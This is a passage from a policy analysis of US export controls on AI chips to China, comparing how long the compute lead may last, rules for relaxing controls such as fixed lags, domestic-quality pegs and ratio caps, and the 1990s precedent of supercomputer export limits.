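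People also disagree about what would happen if AI did start to build its own successors. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said the fundamental question was whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic takes the first view. Nvidia's Jensen Huang takes the second, and regards self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. Someone who expects self-improving AI soon may therefore not expect a decisive advantage soon.

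### How long the window may last

China does not seem close to chip parity. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks Huawei's published plans through 2028 show that it is stuck at an older manufacturing process. He explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei therefore cannot improve its chips by packing in more transistors, as Nvidia can. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China also lags in high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

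Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated the ratio of American compute to all the compute available to Chinese companies under two policies:

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

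Even the last case leaves the United States well ahead in 2030. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would fall from 12:1 to 5:1 in three years if Chinese chipmaking grew quickly. At that rate, it would reach 1:1 in late 2035. The window for chip controls would probably close somewhat earlier, because China's yearly output would catch up before its total stock did. If Chinese chipmaking grew slowly, the ratio would still be rising in 2030, and no end date could be projected.

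### The comparison as an expected value

The timing argument can be written as a formula. Let W be the number of years until chip parity and q the chance that AI becomes decisive within them. V is the worth of the extra lead that controls would then provide. The controls cost c a year, and S is the harm from a stronger Chinese chip industry if AI becomes decisive only after the window has closed. Compared with removing the controls now, keeping them until chip parity is worth:

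value of keeping controls = qV − cW − (1 − q)S

We can get q from a forecast by assuming the chance is the same every year. If the forecaster's median is m years away and the window is W years long, then q = 1 − 2^(−W/m). With a nine-year window, q is 88 percent if the median is 3 years away and 34 percent if it is 15 years away.

The other values are matters of judgement. The first row of the table sets V at 100, c at 1 and S at 50, and each later row changes one assumption:

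| Assumptions | Value of keeping controls, 3-year median | Value of keeping controls, 15-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-year window | +72 | −8 |
| Four-year window | +36 | −29 |
| Fifteen-year window | +80 | +10 |
| Nine-year window, S of 10 instead of 50 | +77 | +18 |
| Nine-year window, V of 25 instead of 100 | +7 | −33 |

In the first row, keeping the controls does better if the timeline is short, and removing them does slightly better if it is long. The two policies break even at a median of about 12.5 years. The numbers are invented, so this break-even point is no guide to policy, but the later rows show which disagreements matter.

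The fifteen-year window is a problem for ITIF and Thompson, who want strict controls on tools. Those controls would delay chip parity, and the longer parity takes, the more likely AI is to become decisive while chip controls still work. Successful tool controls would therefore strengthen the case for keeping chip controls.

The row with a lower S is there because S should include only the harm that removing the controls now would avoid, and most of what Chinese chipmakers have built since 2022 would survive removal. The argument that controls build up a rival is therefore weaker now than it was before the controls began. With the long timeline and the nine-year window, early removal is better only if the avoidable harm is more than about 38 percent of what the lead is worth.

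The last row is a problem for Amodei's argument. If a lead of a few months is unlikely to become a lasting advantage, V is small and even a three-year median barely justifies the controls. His argument therefore depends on AI arriving soon and on the lead being worth a lot when it does. METR's finding supports the first condition more than the second, because faster progress at one company does not show that a rival a few months behind could never catch up.

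### What indefinite controls are for after the window closes

A control that was worth having at the start can become useless without any event that prompts a government to remove it. Once China can make equivalent chips in volume, q is zero and the help already given to Chinese chipmakers cannot be undone, so keeping the control only adds its yearly cost.

Advocates of lasting controls do not say what should happen then. Chhabra told the senators that the main question was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible". Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest instead. Yet its case for acting now depends on a limited window and a lead by 2028. That is a good reason for strict controls over the next few years, but not for keeping them in the 2040s.

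AI might instead become decisive while the United States is still ahead. The controls would then have done what Amodei hoped, but the advantage might not last. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the American models of 2028. The United States would have to use those one or two years for something that outlasts them, such as securing its computer networks or negotiating rules with China from a strong position, both of which Anthropic mentions. A government that named such tasks in advance could tell when the controls had served their purpose.

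Indefinite controls are hardest to defend if AI improves gradually and never becomes clearly decisive. Officials could then say every year that the crucial period was about to begin, and no result would show they were wrong. ICLE recommends that governments state their forecasts openly and set measures for checking them. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 can be checked soon, and a policy that depends on it should change if the forecast proves badly wrong.

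### What early removal risks while the window is open

If AI becomes decisive within a few years, early removal would give China more compute when it matters most. Rhodium Group estimates that enforcing the controls strictly and ending H200 sales would double the compute ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. By the rough conversion used earlier, that would add about three months of lead. A government that later changed its mind could not recall the chips already exported.

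The controls also seem to be working better than when ITIF first called them a failure. Since the remote-access rule of November 2026, Tencent's president has said its model training will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive has warned that its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. These reports are early, and the effects depend on continued enforcement, but removing the controls would end the pressure just as it was starting to have an effect.

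China's import policy makes early removal even less attractive. If the United States removes its controls but China keeps blocking American chips at home, Chinese companies will mainly rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips already made up a third of the compute that China could use for its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Removal would then help China's best AI developers while Huawei kept its protected home market. The United States would give China more access to compute without getting the weaker Chinese chip industry that ITIF promises.

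Both mistakes are hard to undo, but early removal does its harm faster. Selling a large number of chips changes the compute ratio within months, whereas one more year of controls adds only a little to an industry that China has been building for over a decade. In the example above, a 15-year median implies about a 4.5 percent chance each year that AI becomes decisive. With V at 100 and c at 1, another year of controls is worth keeping if it adds less than 3.5 to the harm from China's chip industry. That test has to be repeated each year, and the controls will fail it once Chinese chips are so good and plentiful that withholding American ones provides little lead.

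## Relaxing controls in steps

A government can allow more exports as conditions change, instead of keeping every control or dropping them all. To do this, it needs something to measure and a formula that converts the measurement into permitted sales. American officials and analysts have suggested three such rules. A fixed lag ties permitted sales to the progress of American chips, a domestic-quality peg to the progress of Chinese chips, and a ratio cap to the two countries' total compute.

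### Selling chips a fixed time behind the frontier

Under a fixed-lag rule, officials allow exports of chips no better than the best American chip of a chosen age, such as 18 months. In December 2025, according to Ynetnews' *US Department of Commerce set to allow Nvidia H200 exports to China*, the Commerce Department was preparing to let Nvidia sell China chips about 18 months behind its most advanced products. The plan was a compromise with officials who wanted to block all sales of high-end AI hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier defended sales of the H20 in similar terms, calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

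Under such a rule, the allowed chips improve as fast as American chips do, regardless of what China can make. If American chips double in performance every two years, a chip 18 months behind always has about 59 percent of the best one's performance. Huawei's 910C has about a third of the processing power of Nvidia's B200, so if the B200 were the best American chip, the allowed chip would be about 1.8 times as powerful as China's own. If Chinese chips improved by 20 percent a year, the allowed chip would be 3.4 times as powerful after four years, even though the lag would still be 18 months.

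If Chinese chips instead improved faster than American ones, they would eventually reach 59 percent of the frontier. Permission to buy the older American chips would then be worth little, because Chinese customers could buy equally good ones at home. The rule would still withhold the newest American chips, even after Chinese factories could match them. A fixed lag therefore has no exit, and after that point American companies would lose sales while the rule protected very little.

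A lag also doesn't limit how many chips can be sold. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, so Chinese developers with enough of these chips might be able to train competitive models.

### The January 2026 H200 rule

When BIS put the new policy into a regulation in January 2026, it set a performance ceiling instead of an age. Officials review applications case by case if the chip falls below the ceiling, was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and meets these conditions:

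| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Performance | The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Volume | Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, are at most 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States since the product's launch there |
| American supply | The sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users |
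| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check the specifications of every shipment, if necessary by testing a sample |
| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely |
| Customer checks | The buyer screens its own customers, has physical security, and names remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
| Cloud services | A provider will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission |

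The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial if a company ships the chips to China from another country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a site elsewhere. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China.

That detour allows the government to collect its 25 percent charge, a separate tariff on imported chips that President Trump imposed the day after BIS released its rule. Mondaq (2026) explains that the tariff covers two narrow performance ranges, which match the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups and several other domestic uses, so in practice it falls on chips going abroad. An H200 costs about $27,000, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, so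 the tariff would add up to $6,750. This works against the aim of keeping Chinese customers on American chips, since Huawei's chips carry no such charge.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's 2026 press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the rule's ceiling does not change automatically. By November 2026, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. To restore an 18-month lag, BIS would have to raise the ceiling, as officials did several times with computer exports in the 1990s.

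The 50 percent limit is looser than it sounds because it compares the two countries' purchases of one product, not their total compute. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts the number of H200s it allows at nearly 900,000, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under a million, while Phillips-Robins and Tan say sales could reach 2 million. The limit depends on how many chips Nvidia has shipped to American customers, not how many they still use, so H200s that American data centres have retired still raise the number China can buy.

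If BIS later applied the same limit to newer chips, China could gain much more. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. American companies then add 100 units of export-eligible chips, and Chinese companies buy the 50 units the limit allows. The totals are now 200 and 60, so the United States has about 3.3 times as much compute as China, down from 10 times.

Officials would also struggle to enforce the conditions on customers. A laboratory can check a chip before it leaves the United States, but Tang and Tran note that buyers can redirect chips inside China and use shell companies to hide who controls them. Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company, was among the ten buyers Washington approved. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, concluded that no policy of exporting AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive,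 implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security".

Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

So far, China's own import restrictions have mattered more than the volume limit. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that very few H200s had arrived. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

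### How Congress may fix the ceiling

Congress may soon write a similar ceiling into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the act would codify the limits in the H200 rule. The 18-month mark would give Congress a date to reconsider the ban, but that date does not depend on how far China has caught up.

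As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require officials to refuse licences for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit would be 4,800, or less for very dense chips. Khawam explains that this is meant to stop companies from designing chips just below a threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The bill would also make it hard to adjust exports in steps. Officials could not change the limits until 24 months after the government sends Congress a national AI strategy. Any later change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee and could not harm national security. A rule that follows Chinese progress would need more frequent updates. The lower limit for new chips would prevent Nvidia from designing a chip to match Huawei's latest.

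### Pegging exports to Chinese chips

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a domestic-quality peg, which would let American companies sell China chips as good as the best that Chinese companies make in commercially relevant quantities. Progress at Nvidia would no longer raise the limit on what they could sell. American companies could compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, but not by offering them better chips than they could buy at home.

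Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), made a similar proposal in 2025. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, he first called for a "floating technical benchmark" just above China's existing capability. In a letter published in August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he proposed allowing exports of chips at most marginally better than the best one China can make at scale. Officials would compare chips by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of their links to other chips.

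Such a peg would currently be stricter than the H200 rule, because the 910C has less processing power than the H200. But the result depends on which measures officials use. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is a sixth as powerful as the H200, which would give it less than a quarter of the 910C's processing power. Moolenaar nonetheless argued that the H20 far surpassed what China could make, because it was a powerful and cost-effective chip for running trained models. A peg to processing power alone would have allowed the H20, but might not have if it also covered the chip's strengths in running trained models.

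Officials must also decide what counts as a Chinese chip. In a second letter, from December 2025, Moolenaar cited an analysis that found key components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If the peg is meant to reflect what Chinese factories can make, a chip with a foreign-made processor should not raise it. Moolenaar described Huawei's planned 910D, which the Chinese company SMIC would make, as less capable than the 910C, so a peg to the 910D would allow less.

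Comparing whole systems instead of chips would set a much higher ceiling. The same letter quotes a report that White House officials considering the H200 decision focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which they found performed as well as an Nvidia system with Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips to do this. A peg to systems could therefore have justified selling Blackwell chips to China, when comparing individual chips would have ruled out even the H200.

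The peg does not limit volume, so China could make up for the lower quality of the permitted chips by buying more of them. Four 910C-class chips have about the same processing power as three H200s, so even the stricter ceiling would not protect the American compute advantage if sales were unlimited. For this reason, Phillips-Robins, Tan and Moolenaar would all combine the peg with a limit on total compute.

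### Capping the compute ratio

Under a ratio cap, officials estimate both countries' total AI compute and allow exports only while the American total is at least a set number of times larger. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a ratio of around 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current one. They describe a stricter version from Moolenaar, in which sales would stop if the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and resume if it rose again. Moolenaar's August 2025 letter stated the same limit as a percentage, with the restricted country's compute capped at 10 percent of the American total.

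The amount of compute that the United States can export under a cap is:

permitted exports = American compute / cap − Chinese compute before the exports

If the result is negative, the cap allows no exports. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. An 8-to-1 cap allows China 12.5 units in total, so it can import 2.5. If Chinese factories add 2 units, only 0.5 remains, and if they add 3, China can import nothing:

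| Units added by Chinese factories | Ratio before exports | Exports allowed at 8 to 1 | Exports allowed at 9 to 1 | Exports allowed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 to 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.7 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the rough conversion used earlier, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives only about one month more lead than a ratio of 8 to 1. The difference matters much more to chipmakers, because it determines whether they can sell anything. At a ratio of 10 to 1, Moolenaar's cap allows no exports, although he wants sales to keep China dependent on American hardware.

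A very rough calculation converts these units into chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rented chips implies that Chinese companies have compute equal to about 3.6 million H100s for their most advanced models. If that corresponds to the 10 units in the example, 2.5 units are about 900,000 H200s. This is close to the lower estimates of what the 50 percent limit allows, so the H200 rule could permit about as many sales as an 8-to-1 cap. If the limit allows 2 million H200s, the ratio would fall to about 6.4 to 1.

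The table holds American compute constant, but in practice it grows. Under an 8-to-1 cap, every 8 units the United States adds allow China one more, so exports can continue if Chinese factories add less than an eighth as much as the United States does. Under Rhodium Group's projections for strict enforcement, this cap would let China more than double its compute through imports in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly. If it grew quickly, the ratio would fall below 8 to 1 during 2028 even if the United States sold China nothing.

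### Which rules lead out of controls

A ratio cap allows more exports when China falls behind and fewer when it catches up, while a domestic-quality peg does the opposite. The next table compares them with an 18-month lag at four stages. It again assumes that American chips double in performance every two years, and the later stages are invented:

| Best Chinese chip, as a share of the best American one | Chinese compute per 100 American units | Best chip allowed by an 18-month lag | Best chip allowed by the peg | Exports allowed by an 8-to-1 cap |
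|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 59% | 33% | 2.5 units |
| 60% | 12 | 59% | 60% | 0.5 units |
| 80% | 20 | 59% | 80% | None |
| 100% | 100 | 59% | 100% | None |

Only the peg ends the restriction when China reaches parity. By then, American companies can sell their best chips without any official having had to decide that the controls are over. Under the ratio cap, exports stop long before parity and resume only if the United States pulls ahead again.

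The rules give different results because they protect different things. A ratio cap protects the American advantage in total compute, and with it the ability to run more experiments and more copies of a model. A quality peg stops American progress in chip design from improving what Chinese customers can buy, and lets American chipmakers compete for those customers. A fixed lag keeps only the newest chips out of China. Tang and Tran say the H200 decision left unclear whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops. Officials would have to settle on a goal before choosing a formula.

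Combining the peg with a cap removes the peg's exit, because an export must satisfy both rules. As Chinese factories improve, the peg allows better chips, but the cap allows fewer of them and eventually none. Phillips-Robins and Tan do not propose an end to the cap, and they recommend tightening the rules over time, especially if the government considers selling more powerful chips.

A peg without a cap, however, could end the controls while they still protect a large advantage. Chinese factories might match the best American chip but make too few of them to meet demand. Suppose they have brought China's total to 13 units, against 100 in the United States, and their newest chip is as good as any American one. The peg then allows unlimited sales. If Chinese companies import 40 units, the US-to-China ratio falls from 7.7 to 1.9.

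How soon this happens depends on what "commercially relevant" means, and neither proposal gives a number. If 200,000 chips a year are enough, the peg could open while Chinese factories still meet only a small part of demand. If officials instead count a new Chinese chip only once domestic factories can supply most Chinese buyers with it, the peg would open fully at about the time of chip parity.

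The government could also phase out a cap by lowering the ratio on a published schedule, for example from 8:1 to 4:1 and then 2:1. By the earlier conversion, each halving would give up about 3.25 months of the lead from compute. Alternatively, the cap could lapse once Chinese factories alone had kept the ratio below the cap for several years. That would be risky if the ratio were still 7:1, because imports could then make it fall much faster. The government would therefore also need evidence that China could replace the imports with its own chips.

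### Measuring compute for a cap

Applying the ratio cap would require a more accurate estimate of Chinese compute than anyone has. If the United States has 100 units of compute and its ratio to China's is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, as Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate, China has between 8.3 and 11.1 units. An 8-to-1 cap would then allow between 1.4 and 4.2 units of exports, a threefold difference. Moolenaar's cap would allow 1.7 units if China has 8.3, and none if it has 11.1.

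Small errors in estimating China's total compute become large errors in permitted exports, because exports fill the gap between two much larger numbers. If officials think China has 10 units when it has 11, their estimate is off by about a tenth, but they will allow 2.5 units of exports when the true limit is 1.5.

They must also decide which compute to count. Moolenaar's letter defines China's total as its own production plus the chips sold to it, which omits smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company that had reached the limit at home could then rent more chips abroad without affecting the ratio. Moolenaar would also apply the peg's quality limit to remote access, but this would not limit how many chips a company can rent.

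Under the Senate's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, officials would have to certify before approving a sale that it does not harm the American advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity", but the bill sets no numerical limit. Every sale to China reduces that advantage slightly, so officials could refuse every application or approve them all, depending on how strictly they interpret the test. A numerical cap would be more predictable, but its precision would be misleading unless the estimates behind it improved.

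Moolenaar proposed a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that an error would affect a whole year of orders. The risk is greatest if the cap can only allow all sales or block them all. Suppose officials estimate a ratio of 10.5 to 1 in January and allow unlimited sales until the next estimate. If Chinese companies double their compute in the meantime, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1 before officials stop the sales. BIS could avoid this under the proposal in Moolenaar's 2025 letter, which would let it consider how much each licence adds to China's total.

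More frequent estimates would reduce these errors but make planning harder for chipmakers. Tang and Tran note that shipments depend on long-term commitments, such as booking capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. A company could be left with chips it had made for China if the next estimate lowered the limit.

### Incentives to mislead

The two rules would give China reasons to mislead American officials in opposite directions. Under a peg, a government that wanted better imports would exaggerate the quality of its chips and how many it could make. Phillips-Robins and Tan would ignore prototypes for this reason. Under a ratio cap, a government that wanted more imports would hide chips and understate its production so that it seemed to have room for them. Concealment is probably harder to detect, because outsiders can test a sample chip's performance but cannot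 count all the chips in China.

American companies and officials would have similar incentives. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China benefits under a peg if Washington overrates Huawei, and under a cap if Washington underrates Huawei's output. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 chips in 2025, but by December officials deciding on the H200 were reportedly using estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. The estimates cover different years, but the gap is so large that a government could choose a figure to suit almost any export policy.

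China could also avoid the incentive problem by refusing the chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if buyers also bought a minimum amount of Chinese hardware. Under such a policy, a peg would not give American companies equal access to the Chinese market even if their chips were as good as Chinese chips and cost the same.

### Why mistakes are hard to undo

Chips last for years, so an error in one year's estimate affects the ratio long after officials correct it. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and officials apply an 8-to-1 cap. They think China has 10 units when it has 12.5, so they allow 2.5 units of exports. China now has 15 units, and the true ratio is 6.7 to 1. To restore the intended ratio, American compute would have to grow by a fifth, to 120 units, while Chinese compute did not grow at all.

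If the United States is adding compute quickly, officials can make up for the mistake by allowing fewer exports later. For example, if American compute doubles to 200 units, the cap rises to 25, and officials can subtract the excess from the exports the higher cap would allow. But once Chinese production fills the cap by itself, they have no future exports to cut, so they lose the ability to correct mistakes just as China is catching up.

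Refusing too many sales is easier to correct because the government can approve more the following year, though some customers may have switched to Chinese chips by then. Phillips-Robins and Tan therefore say officials must choose which mistake to risk. They recommend a conservative ratio if the greater danger is underestimating China, and a more generous one if the greater danger is losing sales that would not have harmed national security.

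## How US controls on supercomputer exports were relaxed

The United States required an export licence for computers above a set speed. Between 1994 and 2002, it raised that threshold seven times, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a different measure. This is the closest precedent for relaxing the controls on AI chips, because officials had to keep raising a numerical limit as the products it covered got faster.

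### How the limit rose

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. That became impossible once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. According to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Commerce Department began lifting export controls on them in January 1985.

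Supercomputers were easier to control, since only a few American and Japanese companies made them. The two governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales and at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, which ordinary engineering workstations soon began to exceed. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000, but Japan agreed only to 1,500. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) attributes the changes of these years largely to lobbying by the computer industry, which met little resistance because the Cold War was over.

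In January 1996, the administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the AI Diffusion Rule did in 2025:

| Tier | Countries | Fastest computer allowed without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | No limit |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Southeast Asia, South Africa, parts of central Europe | 10,000 |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the Middle East and others | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
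| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No exports |

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, trace the later changes. The first two rows below give the general definition of a supercomputer, and the others give the limits for tier 3:

| Date announced | Limit for military users (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian users (MTOPS) |
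|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian users in China doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so some would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

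Officials set the later limits by forecasting what manufacturers would soon sell in volume. They set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS, for example, because they expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The limit therefore followed the American mass market. A domestic-quality peg would instead follow Chinese chips, and a ratio cap would follow the two countries' total compute.

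### Three premises and two bounds

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the Stanford study to put such decisions on a firmer footing. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that a control on fast computers makes sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without such computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
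3. The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

If no such problems or countries exist, the control has no purpose. If the computers cannot be controlled, it has no effect.

Goodman and colleagues turned the premises into a range of workable thresholds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, either by making it or by buying a model too common to track. They judged how hard a model was to track by its size, price, sales volume, sales channels and ease of upgrading, and assumed that governments lose control of a model about two years after its launch.

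The upper bound comes from military needs. The researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer that could do each job, then looked for important jobs just above the lower bound. A threshold above those jobs would allow the export of computers able to do them. Even important military jobs could require modest computing power. Engineers had designed the F-22, America's most advanced fighter aircraft, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer.

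In mid-1995, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of underwater acoustic sensors, began at around 7,000, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at around 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore give up very few military uses beyond those already lost. The researchers expected exporters to gain little at first, because manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines that fast, but they thought demand would grow greatly within one to three years as prices fell. The government chose 7,000 for civilian users in tier 3.

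Goodman and colleagues expected the range to disappear soon. The lower bound would reach about 7,600 in 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, by their estimate, and the controls would then be unable to restrict either group of uses. They therefore recommended a new analysis at least once a year.

The method also implies that the control should end if the fastest uncontrollable computer becomes able to do every job that matters, because no threshold could then satisfy all three premises. That point gets closer as uncontrollable computers improve and better algorithms reduce the computing power that each job needs, but new jobs that need faster computers can postpone it. The study found that it had already arrived for some of the original reasons for the controls, because the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon was no longer controllable.

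In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few uses were at once extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and dependent on computers that governments could still control. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, also reported that the security agencies had found no definitive line between militarily useful and harmless levels of computing power. Without such a line, officials had little to stop them from raising the limit whenever more powerful computers came on the market.

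### The Russian laboratory and the response of Congress

The 1996 rule left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military or civilian and therefore whether they needed a licence. The number of licences approved fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Over roughly the same period, American companies sold 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number at 16 and identify the site as Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back but, after two years of negotiations, settled for their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the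 same town.

A few years earlier, the laboratory's head of computational mathematics had helped write a paper on how to avoid such cases. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues suggested that the West could ease its controls if Russia showed it was able and willing to keep computers from military use. They warned that Russia had become more willing to cooperate but less able to control its institutions.

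Congress tightened the rules for tier 3 in the defence authorisation act for 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and if any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Officials also had to check each computer after delivery. Before raising the notification level, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses such computers had and how those uses would affect national security.

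The checks were hard to carry out. China had not allowed them before June 1998, and by January 2002 American officials still had about 700 to do. A visit could confirm where a computer was, but not what its owner used it for.

The act also prevented the president from ending the control. In January 2001, President Clinton said he supported abolishing export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard for them remained, but he kept them because the law required it. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements. By then the president had raised the limit so far that the control affected little trade. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and officials approved 15.

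### What the auditors found

GAO examined the reasons for several of these increases and repeatedly found them inadequate. In 1998 it reported that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had suggested, for instance, that a model becomes hard to track once manufacturers have sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide to settle many cases. The government had also asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but they lacked the data and covered only American uses.

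GAO found little foreign competition. American subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and their main rivals were three Japanese companies, two of which reported no sales to tier 3 countries. The best computers that China, India and Russia could make themselves reached roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, not counting a faster Chinese model that American officials could not confirm.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, and that what mattered was how widely computers, including American ones, were available around the world. The Stanford method supports Commerce here, since a country that can easily get an American computer does not need a foreign one. But if officials count leaked American products as a reason to relax a control, the less they do to stop leaks, the sooner they can justify ending it. Johnson (2000) added in *Export Controls*,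 testimony for GAO, that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so nobody could check the government's claim.

The Bureau of Export Administration later said events had confirmed the 1995 study's forecast that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the civilian limit was based on a stronger forecast, that computers of about 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997.

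The president's reports to Congress had similar gaps. The report justifying the 28,000 MTOPS limit covered 22 military uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 at or below that speed. To justify a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, officials relied on what the industry told them, and the next president's report named ten companies that would sell computers of about that speed in early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of them, Unisys, was making such a computer that May.

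Raising the limit to 190,000 also ended control over almost everything it had once protected. Computers at or below that speed could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a 1990s list of military uses, from aircraft design to processing signals from towed sonar, and the new limit exceeded the speed given for each.

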